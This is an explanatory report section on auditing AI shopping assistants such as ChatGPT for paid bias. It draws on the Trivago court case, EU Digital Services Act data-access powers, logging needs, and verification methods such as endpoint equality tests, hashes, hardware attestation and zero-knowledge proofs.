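The penalty was therefore smaller than the extra revenue, although Trivago spent most of its Australian revenue on advertising. The consumers' loss is an estimate because Trivago knew which clicks had led to bookings only for booking sites that shared this information, where 2.96% of clicks did. If that rate held everywhere, the average loss was roughly 22 dollars per booking.

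### What made the proof possible

The ACCC had a precise claim to test. The judge read "best price" as "cheapest price" because the advertisements referred to different prices for the same room. The experts then only had to compare prices. If Trivago had promised "great hotels for you", the 66.8% figure would have proved very little.

The judge found that by displaying one offer so prominently, Trivago also made a second, vaguer claim, that the offer was either the cheapest or more attractive in some other way. Parkes searched the site and found that more expensive top offers tended to have better extras, such as free cancellation. He argued that booking sites bid more for good offers, so the fee was indirectly a sign of quality. The judge rejected this, partly because nobody knew how the booking sites set their bids. Trivago's algorithm also did not use extras such as breakfast or Wi-Fi,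 which counted against the company.

This part of the proof would be much harder to repeat with a chatbot. Trivago's algorithm had a short list of inputs, so the experts could establish that free breakfast was not among them. A language model receives whole web pages, so if one mentions that an espresso machine is quiet, nobody can rule out that this affected the recommendation, and the company can always point to some advantage of the recommended machine.

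The algorithm also gave the same score every time for the same inputs. Bajanov didn't have Trivago's weights at first, but could work backwards from the scores. Parkes later used the real weights, which hardly changed the results.

Finally, Trivago had stored the losing offers, including those it had hidden because of their low fees. A researcher who copied prices from the website would have missed the hidden ones, which were sometimes the cheapest.

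Missing records hurt Trivago's case. One input adjusted the fee by a "landing page score", which Trivago said measured how good a booking site's web page was. Neither expert could see how the score was calculated, and Trivago called no employee to explain it, so the judge refused to accept that it measured quality.

### What the Digital Services Act opens up

The ACCC had the legal power to demand information from Trivago. In the EU, the main powers to demand information about ChatGPT come from its designation as a very large online search engine (VLOSE) under the Digital Services Act (DSA). OpenAI has until January 2027 to comply with the duties this adds, according to the European Commission's *Commission Designates ChatGPT, Reddit, Roblox Under Digital Services Act*.

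| Article | What it provides | Who gets it | When it binds ChatGPT |
|---|---|---|---|
| 37 | An independent audit every year | The auditor, then the public in a report | January 2027, with a first report probably in 2028 |
| 39 | A repository of advertisements | Everyone | January 2027 |
| 40(1) and 40(3) | Data, and explanations of algorithms | The Commission and the Irish regulator | January 2027 |
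| 40(4) | Internal data | Vetted researchers | January 2027, after a successful application |
| 40(12) | Publicly accessible data | Researchers, including those at non-profits | January 2027 |
| 69 and 72 | Inspections, access to databases and orders to keep documents | The Commission | Probably since the designation |

The last row is less certain than the others. The four-month delay in the European Union's *Digital Services Act* (2022) applies to the company's added duties. The Commission's powers of investigation are in a different chapter, which has no such delay.

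Article 37 requires the company to pay for the audit, give the auditor access to all relevant data and premises, and answer questions. The auditor can't have sold the company other services on the same matters in the year before the audit, and the fee can't depend on the result. The Commission designated the first companies in April 2023, and they published their audit reports in late November 2024. If ChatGPT's first report takes as long, it would appear around the end of March 2028.

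The audit covers only duties under the DSA, so even a favourable report would leave a large gap. OpenAI's clearest duty to publish its main parameters (the factors that matter most in a ranking) comes from the Platform-to-Business Regulation, and the DSA's version of that duty probably doesn't apply to ChatGPT. An auditor could therefore approve OpenAI's compliance without checking whether price affects the order of merchants. The audit should cover the option Article 38 requires for recommendations that don't use profiling.

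Article 40(3) is more useful. It lets a regulator ask the company to explain the design, logic, functioning and testing of its algorithms, according to Hannes Snellman's *Art. 40 DSA*. The information about testing may be the most valuable, because companies often show different versions of a product to random groups of users, and such experiments are better evidence of cause and effect than ordinary records. The Trivago judgment quotes an employee who wrote in an email that font sizes and colours significantly affected what users did. If OpenAI has tested how a new source of product data changes recommendations, the regulator could ask about the results.

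According to PPC Land, the ad repository must list each advertisement's content, advertiser, dates, targeting parameters and the number of people it reached, and keep this information for a year after the ad last appeared. This would give auditors reliable dates for comparing answers before and after a coffee brand starts advertising. But the repository covers only advertisements, so it would not reveal commissions or partnerships. A company can also run its repository badly. In December 2025 the Commission fined the social network X 120 million euros, partly for problems with its repository.

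The powers in Articles 69 and 72 come closest to what the Trivago experts had. Commission officials can enter a company's premises, copy its records and demand explanations of its algorithms and business practices. They can bring outside experts. The Commission can also order a company to give access to its databases and to keep documents.

OpenAI may dispute how much of ChatGPT the DSA covers. Its spokesperson told PYMNTS, for *ChatGPT Faces Greater Regulatory Oversight by EU*, that "ChatGPT search operates as a search service under the DSA". That wording leaves out answers the model writes without searching. But the Commission says its powers extend to "any related system" where applicable.

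### How researchers' requests have fared

Under Article 40(4), researchers apply to a national regulator, which decides whether to order the company to provide the data. The European Centre for Algorithmic Transparency's *FAQs* (2025) explains the procedure. Applicants must belong to a research organisation, be independent of commercial interests and be able to keep the data secure. The independence requirement would exclude the marketing and monitoring companies that have produced much of the evidence on ads and shopping in ChatGPT.

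The data must also help researchers study "systemic risks" in the EU. The DSA counts negative effects on fundamental rights, such as consumer protection, among these risks. A researcher could argue that an assistant as widely used as ChatGPT causes systemic harm if it steers many people towards more expensive products.

*Data Access for Researchers under the Digital Services Act*, by Seiling, Iglesias Keller and colleagues, interprets the article as covering recommendation histories and internal documents. For ChatGPT, Ireland's media regulator, Coimisiún na Meán, makes the final decision because OpenAI's European company is in Dublin. A researcher elsewhere in the EU can apply through their own country's regulator, which makes a first assessment and forwards the application, according to Coimisiún na Meán's *Vetted Researcher Data Access*.

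The procedure opened in October 2025, after the Commission had adopted detailed rules. The European Commission (2026) reported that national regulators had received 49 applications by 19 May 2026, mostly for data from social media platforms. Brandstätter (2026) reported in *First research requests to access Big Tech data are under review* that no researcher had yet obtained any data. In Germany, applicants had withdrawn six of the eight requests filed by the end of 2025. The law firm Matheson noted in the first half of 2026 that the Irish regulator had not yet used its power and had reportedly rejected one application. Goanta and Iamnitchi (2026), whose own request failed, have published advice for later applicants in *If at first you don’t succeed*.

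The request closest to this subject concerns Google's AI Overviews. AlgorithmWatch writes in *Are Google AI Overviews killing media pluralism?* that it filed the request with the German regulator in the week the procedure opened. It wants to know how many people still visit websites after a search and how many just read Google's summary. Vermeulen and Lemoine wrote in September 2026 that AlgorithmWatch was already using its access, but AlgorithmWatch's own account mentions only a request.

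Even if Google provides these figures, they will show what users do after an answer, not how Google chose its sources or products. A request about recommendation criteria would have to cover the candidates the system considered. MLex's *Google’s AI Overviews face EU compliance review under EU’s DSA* reports that Google submitted a risk assessment before it launched AI Overviews in the EU, so the company has presumably examined some of the risks itself.

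Publicly accessible data is easier to request, but companies respond very differently. X rejected about three quarters of applications, while TikTok approved about three quarters, according to the research blog snurb.info. *Research Opportunities and Challenges of the EU's Digital Services Act* (2025) suggests one reason for reluctance, noting that platforms have restricted access to stop competitors from training AI on their data.

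It is also unclear what counts as publicly accessible in ChatGPT. Unlike a post on X, a recommendation doesn't exist until someone asks for it, and normally only that person can see it. If answers to logged-out visitors count, Article 40(12) could help people who run simulated users. According to Digital Watch's *EU decision regulates researcher access to data under the DSA*, the Commission found in its decision against X that a platform can't use its contract terms to ban researchers from scraping (collecting data with software).

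### What an assistant would have to store

A company can object to a data request by saying it doesn't have the data. The DSA requires it to keep the documents supporting its risk assessments for at least three years, but has no general rule requiring it to store the inputs to each recommendation. The records that users can export can't replace these inputs because they lack the system prompt and the commercial terms.

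To repeat the Trivago proof, OpenAI would need the following for each recommendation in the sample.

| Record | Trivago's equivalent | What an auditor could check with it |
|---|---|---|
| Version of the system prompt | The rules of the algorithm | Whether the operator told the model to favour anyone |
| Model version, settings and random numbers | The weights in the score | Whether a rerun gives the same answer |
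| Retrieved candidates, including those left out | All offers, including hidden ones | Whether a cheaper suitable machine was available |
| Product data as the system received them | Hotel prices | Whether the price or stock was wrong at the time |
| Memory and custom instructions used | The user's city and travel dates | Whether the choice fitted the user |
| Commercial terms on that day | Fee per click | Whether the chosen seller paid more than the others |

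Auditors need the data "as the system received them" because prices can change before the system updates them. Trivago kept some prices for up to four hours before requesting new ones, so its top offer could be out of date. If ChatGPT recommends a machine at 289 euros just after the shop has raised the price to 310, only a copy of the data it received can show whether it ignored the user's limit or used an outdated price.

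The retrieved pages would take up the most space, but many answers use the same pages, so OpenAI could store each version of a page once and record which answers used it. It would also have to keep the old models, because nobody can rerun a deleted model from its name alone.

The candidates are harder to define than in Trivago's case, because the model can name a machine that was in its training data but appears on none of the retrieved pages. No list contains all the machines it could have named this way, so even a complete log of the inputs would leave out some of the options.

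### Why a replay may not isolate the cause

With all these records, an engineer could run the same request again. If the random numbers are the same and the software behaves identically, the answer should be the same too. A matching answer confirms that the log is complete, but it doesn't explain why the assistant made that recommendation.

To find a cause, the engineer has to change something, such as removing a paid review from the retrieved pages. A single pair of answers could differ by chance, so the engineer runs both versions many times with new random numbers. Suppose 60% of answers recommend machine A with the review and 45% do without it. The review then raises A's chances by 15 percentage points.

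That still doesn't settle what happened to our user in Spain, who got machine A in a single answer. Out of every 100 such users, 60 get A with the review and 45 would get it without. At least 15 of the 60 must therefore owe the recommendation to the review. At most 55 do, because only 55 users in 100 would not have got A anyway. In general,

$$\frac{p_1-p_0}{p_1} \;\le\; \text{share of A's recommendations due to the review} \;\le\; \frac{\min(p_1,\,1-p_0)}{p_1},$$

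which here gives a range from 25% to 92%. A regulator could use the 15 points to show that paid reviews influence ChatGPT, but a user who demands compensation for one purchase would have a much weaker case. (The formula applies if $p_1$ is at least as large as $p_0$.)

Payment may also work through a part of the system that the replay holds constant. In Trivago's algorithm, the fee was a number that the experts could change, but a merchant's commission might never reach the language model. If the commission caused the software to fetch that merchant's pages, a replay with the same pages would repeat its effect, and the engineer would find no difference. The engineer would have to rerun the search without the commission, on a stored copy of the web pages and product data available on the day of the original search. If payment influenced training, the only direct test would be to train a second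 model without that influence, which would be extremely expensive.

Auditors with access to the company's records would also face the Trivago experts' disagreement. Those experts had the algorithm and the same data, yet one put the importance of price at about 1% and the other at 45% or more. For example, the espresso machines that ChatGPT considers for a 300-euro budget may all cost about the same. An auditor who only analyses the logs would then find that price hardly matters, even though a machine at twice the price would never appear. Before opening the records, the auditor should therefore decide whether to explain past recommendations or to predict what would happen if a price changed.

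### Privacy and trade secrets

These records are sensitive because a log that includes memory may reveal a user's illness or debts, even if they only asked about coffee. Google objected on similar grounds in April 2026, when the European Commission wanted it to share search data with rivals, including AI chatbots, under the Digital Markets Act. Google complained of "dangerously ineffective privacy protections" (Crofts, 2026, *Google says privacy at risk in EU 'overreach'*).

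An auditor of recommendation criteria needs much less data than a rival search engine does. The Trivago experts worked with three days of offers. A random sample of about 9,600 independent answers is enough to estimate a share to within one percentage point, however many answers there are in total. At 50 million shopping queries a day, OpenAI would have to keep roughly one in 5,200 answers from a single day. It would need a separate sample for each country and type of product it makes claims about. For claims about merchants and fees, it could also delete the memory from the log, but then no one could replay the answers that depended on that memory.

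Contracts can also protect privacy. Google's licence for search data bans recipients from trying to identify people or passing the data on, and requires them to delete it within a year, according to PPC Land. But only one company has taken the licence, and it acquired only a small sample. The Commission treats this as evidence that the programme doesn't work. Conditions that protect privacy well are of little use to auditors if hardly anyone can meet them or if the remaining data isn't enough to answer their questions.

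Companies also object that their records contain trade secrets, and this objection can keep even finished reports from the public. The Commission refused to consider releasing X's 2023 risk assessment to a journalist, citing X's commercial interests, an investigation and an audit. The European Ombudswoman criticised how the Commission had handled the request, according to Digital Watch's *European Ombudsman criticises Commission over X risk report access*.

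The objection is stronger against publication than against inspection. In the Trivago case, the experts discussed the algorithm in closed court, and the judge left the confidential details out of his judgment. The public still learned that more expensive offers had won in 66.8% of listings and what effect Trivago's minimum fee had, though the fee itself remained secret.

The DSA allows a similar compromise. A company can ask the regulator to change a researcher's request if fulfilling it would expose trade secrets or weaken security, but the company must propose another way to provide the data. It can also suggest conditions of access, such as a secure room where researchers may run calculations but not copy the records. Under the 2025 rules, published on EUR-Lex, these suggestions don't bind the regulator. A researcher could learn whether merchants that pay higher commissions are recommended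 more often without learning any merchant's rate.

### New York and financial recommendations

Regulators can sometimes investigate payments without first understanding the model. New York regulators want to know who is paying when AI assistants recommend credit cards and bank accounts, according to PYMNTS's *New York Regulators Examine the Business Behind AI Financial Advice* (2026). A company can answer that from its contracts and accounting records, even if it has stored none of its assistant's answers.

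The contracts alone would not show that payment changed the advice. But credit cards would suit a Trivago-style comparison better than espresso machines, because much of a card's value can be calculated. A customer might spend $1,000 a month, always pay the bill in full and care only about cost. Card A has no annual fee and returns 1.5% of spending, or $180 a year. Card B returns 2%, or $240, but charges a $95 annual fee, which leaves $145, so Card A is better by $35.

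With stored answers from customers like this one, a regulator could count how often the assistant recommended the worse card, and in what share of those cases the bank behind it had paid more than the bank behind the better card. The equivalent share for Trivago was 95.9%. A high share would give the regulator a good reason to demand a rerun without the payments. It would not prove that the model had responded to the payments, since banks that pay more may also advertise more and appear on more of the pages the assistant retrieves.

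## Proving that the audited system is the one people use

An audit describes the system that answered the auditor, which may not be the one that answers the public. OpenAI may update ChatGPT between the audit and the report, send easy questions to a smaller model, or test a new version on some of its users. A company could also deliberately treat auditors differently from everyone else.

Trials are particularly easy to miss. Suppose OpenAI tests a new way of choosing espresso machines on 5% of accounts. An auditor with ten accounts has a 60% chance of having none in the trial (0.95 to the power of 10), however many questions the auditor asks from each account. If an auditor has only one account and it is in the trial, all 714 answers will come from the trial version.

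Four techniques can help to connect the two systems. An endpoint, in the table, is any address where a system answers requests.

| Technique | What it shows | Who can check it | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Statistical identity test | Whether two endpoints answer alike | Anyone who can question both | A few hundred questions |
| Published hash | That a prompt or ranking rule is the one the company committed to earlier | Anyone who gets to see the text | Almost nothing |
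| Secure hardware | Which software ran | Anyone who trusts the chip's maker | Slightly slower answers |
| Zero-knowledge proof | That a computation followed a committed model or rule | Anyone who has the proof | Often hundreds of times the computing time of the answer |

### Comparing samples from two endpoints

Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, put the same prompts to two endpoints and compare the answers with a statistic called the maximum mean discrepancy:

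$$\text{MMD} = E[k(y,y')] + E[k(w,w')] - 2E[k(y,w)].$$

Here *y* and *y′* are two answers from the first endpoint, *w* and *w′* are two from the second, and *k* measures how similar two answers to the same prompt are. If both endpoints draw their answers from the same distribution, the three averages are equal and the MMD is zero.

For example, let *k* be 1 if two answers recommend the same espresso machine and 0 if they don't. Suppose the first endpoint recommends machine A 60% of the time and B 40%, and the second does the reverse. Two answers from the same endpoint then agree 52% of the time and two from different endpoints 48%, so the MMD is 0.52 + 0.52 − 0.96 = 0.08. To find out whether chance could explain such a value, the auditor repeatedly shuffles the answers between the two groups and counts how often the shuffled groups differ at least as much.

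The *k* that Gao and colleagues prefer counts the positions at which two answers have the same token. With 25 prompts and about ten answers to each, the test had a median power of 77.4% against models that ran at lower numerical precision or carried a hidden watermark. In summer 2024 the team tested 31 commercial endpoints for Meta's Llama models, at less than $1 per audit. Eleven differed from the weights (the learned numbers that make up a model) that Meta had released.

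Routing makes the differences harder to detect, because only some answers come from the other model. *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (Cai, Shi and colleagues, 2025) found that the test did no better than chance when a fifth of the answers came from a compressed version of the model. *API-TAIL* (TokenRhythm Technologies, 2026) looks for individual answers that the claimed model would be very unlikely to give. In 13 of 16 settings, it had at least a 69% chance, with 200 requests, of detecting a second model that wrote 10% of the answers. It wrongly flagged endpoints that served only the claimed model at most 6.9% of the time. In one setting it never detected the second model, which was an earlier release of the claimed one. In the settings where the researchers compared methods, Gao and colleagues' test had no power. The same was true of the test in *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based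 Uniformity Test* (Zhu, Ye and colleagues, 2025), which compares an endpoint with a local copy of the model. API-TAIL also needs the model's weights, so outsiders can't use it on ChatGPT or Gemini.

*Is Your LLM Relay Serving What It Claims?* (Miao, Huang and colleagues, 2026) tests closed models with five prompts that ask the model to pick an item from a list, such as a number, a letter or a colour. Models differ in how often they pick each item, so 50 answers to each prompt work as a fingerprint. For four models, including GPT-6 Sol and Claude Sonnet 5.5, the test was right more than 99.5% of the time. An audit cost between 0.3 and 4.8 US cents, once the researchers had collected 5,000 answers from a trusted endpoint for comparison.

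The test also reacts to changes in the system prompt, even when the model stays the same. This may help an auditor, since a new system prompt could change which products the assistant favours. But the test can't show what changed. Two systems that choose colours in the same way may also still recommend different products if they fetch different pages, so the auditor should include shopping questions in the test.

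OpenAI doesn't give outsiders a trusted reference endpoint for ChatGPT's consumer interface. An auditor could instead have volunteers and the audit accounts ask the same questions at the same time in temporary chats, then compare the answers. A difference would show that the audit's results may not apply to the volunteers. Finding no difference wouldn't prove that all users get the same system, since a trial on 5% of accounts could easily go unnoticed.

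Two related tests are narrower. *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (2026) describes a way to detect updates with inputs for which two tokens are almost tied as the model's first choice, so that even a tiny change to the model can noticeably change its answers. The method works at low randomness settings, so it suits an API audit better than one of the ChatGPT website. Prompt Detective, which *Don't Change My View* (2025) adapts to look for ideological bias, compares answers to determine whether a service uses a known system prompt. If OpenAI published ChatGPT's prompt, an auditor could use a test like this to check whether ChatGPT was really using it.

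### Committing to a rule in advance

A company can also commit to its rules without publishing them. It uses a hash function, which turns any text into a short code. Anyone can compute the code from the text, but nobody can feasibly recover the text from the code or find a second text with the same code.

Suppose a shop's assistant has the rule "Recommend machines within the user's price limit. Do not favour any seller." The codes below are invented and shortened.

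| Step | What happens |
|---|---|
| Commit | On 1 March the shop adds a long random number to the rule, hashes both together and publishes the result, 9f3a |
| Serve | During March the shop signs every answer together with the code 9f3a |
| Reveal | In April the shop gives a regulator the rule and the random number |
| Check | The regulator hashes them and compares the result with 9f3a |

If the shop had quietly added "unless the seller pays commission" before committing, the rule it showed the regulator in April would have to include those words. If the shop left them out, the regulator would compute a completely different code, say 41d7. The random number prevents competitors from discovering the rule by hashing likely guesses and checking for a match. *A Framework for Cryptographic Verifiability of End-to-End AI Pipelines* (2025) explains that a company can reveal the committed information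 to a regulator or keep it secret by using the commitment in a zero-knowledge proof.

Hashes would also help with trials. If each answer displayed a hash unique to the version that produced it, auditors would know which version they had tested, and users could see whether they were using the same one.

But a matching code shows only that the shop had this rule on 1 March. The software could have used another rule and still attached 9f3a to its answers. The signature would then be evidence of a false statement, but someone would first have to discover that the statement was false. The other two techniques connect the committed rule to the answer itself.

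### Hardware that signs what ran

Some processors can run software in a protected area called a trusted execution environment. In a process called attestation, the chip hashes the software when it loads and signs the hash with a secret key that even the company running the service can't read. A user then checks the signature and compares the hash with the one the company has published.

*Trusted Model Environment for Private Semantic Computations* (2026) describes hardware that signs, for each answer, a hash of the system prompt, inputs, model and output. If an assistant worked this way, a user could verify that a recommendation came from the same model and system prompt that an auditor had tested.

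Protection causes a fairly small slowdown. Cai and colleagues ran a Llama model with 8 billion parameters (weights) on an Nvidia H100 chip. With 64 requests at once, which is closer to how a busy service operates, protection reduced the number of tokens produced per second by 2.9%. With a single request, the reduction was 15.4%.

Users no longer have to trust the company's description of its software, but they have to trust the chip's maker and the chip's security. They also need to know which software the hash identifies. Cai and colleagues point out that this requires open software and a way to distribute or verify the hashes of models. If OpenAI kept its software secret, a signature would show only that the same unknown program had answered both the auditor and the user. The auditor's measurements would still apply to the program the user got, as long as the fetched pages and memory were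 comparable.

### Proving a computation without revealing it

A zero-knowledge proof is a piece of data that lets others verify that a computation was correct without revealing some of its inputs. A company could commit to its weights and then prove that a particular answer came from them. The user would not need to trust the company or a chip maker.

The technique is well suited to ranked lists because scoring them takes little computation. A price-comparison site needs about 700 multiplications to score 140 espresso machines on five attributes, whereas a language model with 7 billion parameters needs roughly 7 billion for every token. The site could prove that it ranked the machines by the formula it had committed to, and that the formula gave commissions a weight of zero, without revealing the other weights. The proof would not rule out a commission affecting the ranking through another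 input, such as a "quality" score that depended on it.

For language models, the main obstacle is the time it takes to produce the proof. The measurements below come from *Bits Under ZK-LLM* (2026), *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (2026) and Song's *FlashProve-Next* (2026).

| Model | Tokens | Time to prove | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Small, 124 million parameters | 16 | 104 seconds | *Bits Under ZK-LLM* |
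| GPT-2 Large, 774 million | 16 | 526 seconds | *Bits Under ZK-LLM* |
| A model with 270 million | 1,024 | 1,278 seconds | *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* |
| A model with 7 billion | 1,024 | 34 seconds | *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* |
| Qwen3-0.6B, 596 million | 152 | 3,878 seconds | Song |

The times don't simply increase with model size, because the hardware differed and so did what each system proved. Times differ even with the same proof system. The table lists 34 seconds for zkLLM, but *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026) measured 388 seconds with it on Llama-2-7B. That paper also proposes a much faster method, which commits to a computation in 5.8 milliseconds but checks only the parts of the model along one path and has to reveal their weights.

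In Song's proof, one published commitment covers the model's weights, the hidden system prompt and the rule for choosing each token. In the example in the table, the model took 3.84 seconds to produce some hidden reasoning and a ten-token answer. A gaming graphics card then took over an hour to generate the proof, and checking it took 12 seconds.

The fastest systems now handle much larger models. *Sable* (2026) needs 0.48 to 0.75 trillionths of a second per parameter and token for Qwen2.5-32B, or about 0.015 to 0.024 seconds per token. Sable's proofs are not yet zero-knowledge, but an earlier system, FlashProve, is about as fast by this measure and keeps the model secret. Shopping answers take a long time to prove because the model also reads the fetched pages. If 37 pages supplied 1,000 tokens each, Sable would need roughly 10 to 15 minutes at this rate, and probably longer because the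 time per token tends to rise with the length of the text. *Zero-Knowledge Proof Based Verifiable Inference of Models* (2025) describes a framework that can support DeepSeek-V3, which has 671 billion parameters, while keeping the proof's size and checking time constant. This makes the proof easier for the user to check, but the company must still do the computation needed to produce it.

*IMMACULATE* (2026) describes a method in which a company keeps about a kilobyte of data per token and produces proofs only for randomly chosen answers. If 10% of answers came from another model, 29 random checks would have a 95% chance of including at least one of them. At 388 seconds per proof, the checks would take about three hours.

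### What the proofs leave open

A verified system prompt can still contain a biased rule. If our shop had committed to the rule "mention the house brand first", every signature and proof would still be valid. With a zero-knowledge proof, the public wouldn't see the rule, so a regulator or auditor would have to read it.

Proving that the weights are unchanged doesn't show which criteria they encode, either. In the mock-shop experiments, Gemini 2.5 Flash's preference for the top row grew within weeks under the same model name. Hashes could have shown whether Google changed the weights during that time, but not that the model preferred the top row.

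The proofs also don't establish that the inputs are true. Song explicitly excludes the truth of information from outside tools, so a valid proof could cover a recommendation based on a fake review or an outdated price.

A small change to an answer can change what it recommends. By default, Song's system tolerates violations of the token-choice rule in just under half of the generated tokens. A stricter limit of 10% would make proving about 6.6 times as expensive and would still allow almost 30 violations in a 300-token answer, enough to change a brand name, which usually takes up only a few tokens. The system is designed to detect a company that saves money by running a cheaper model, but someone who wants to verify a product recommendation needs a proof that covers every token.

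### Access from outside and inside

*Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) argues that asking questions from outside is not enough, and that auditors should be able to examine a model's internal workings and the documentation, code and data behind it. For recommendations, the argument is convincing when a company says its list of criteria is complete, because outsiders can't vary a hidden factor such as commission, while someone who can read the ranking code might find it in minutes.

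*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) treats outside access as the minimum for any informative audit, because it provides evidence of how the system itself behaves. Outside tests are also the only ones the company doesn't control. The company chooses which documents to hand over and usually has to explain them, whereas outsiders choose their own questions and don't need to understand the code. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* also says the results are guaranteed to match how the system would behave in practice. That claim is too strong, because the company controls which version the auditor tests and could give the public a different one.

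Whether outside testing or internal access works better depends on the claim. If outsiders reliably find that payment changes ChatGPT's answers, OpenAI can't refute them by producing a neutral system prompt, since the effect may come from retrieval or training. But if outsiders find nothing, only internal access can show whether the system uses commissions in a calculation that their questions never triggered. Auditors with internal access still need outside tests to check that the code and records they received belong to the system people use.

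### What assistants offer today

No major assistant appears to offer such proofs for its recommendations. In *Beyond Training*, Ansari (2026) reviewed what Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Amazon Web Services offered in September 2026. None provided zero-knowledge proofs of their models' answers or let API customers verify that a model had run in secure hardware. All four could return sources with an answer, but the models wrote the citations themselves and the records of what they had retrieved were not tamper-evident. Anthropic and Google signed passages of their models' reasoning, but mainly so that their own systems could recognise those passages later. A shopper can't use these signatures to check which model or rule produced a recommendation.

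Ansari expects attested answers to become feasible within two to three years and puts zero-knowledge proofs in a category that needs roughly five to ten years. The second estimate may be too cautious, since Sable's results for a 32-billion-parameter model came out two months later. Attestation depends more on whether companies are willing to use it, because the hardware already exists.

Publishing hashes requires no new technology. OpenAI could publish a hash of ChatGPT's system prompt and merchant-ranking rules every time it changes them, and deposit the full texts with the Irish regulator. Auditors could then state exactly which version the company said they were testing, and the regulator could read the rules for that version.
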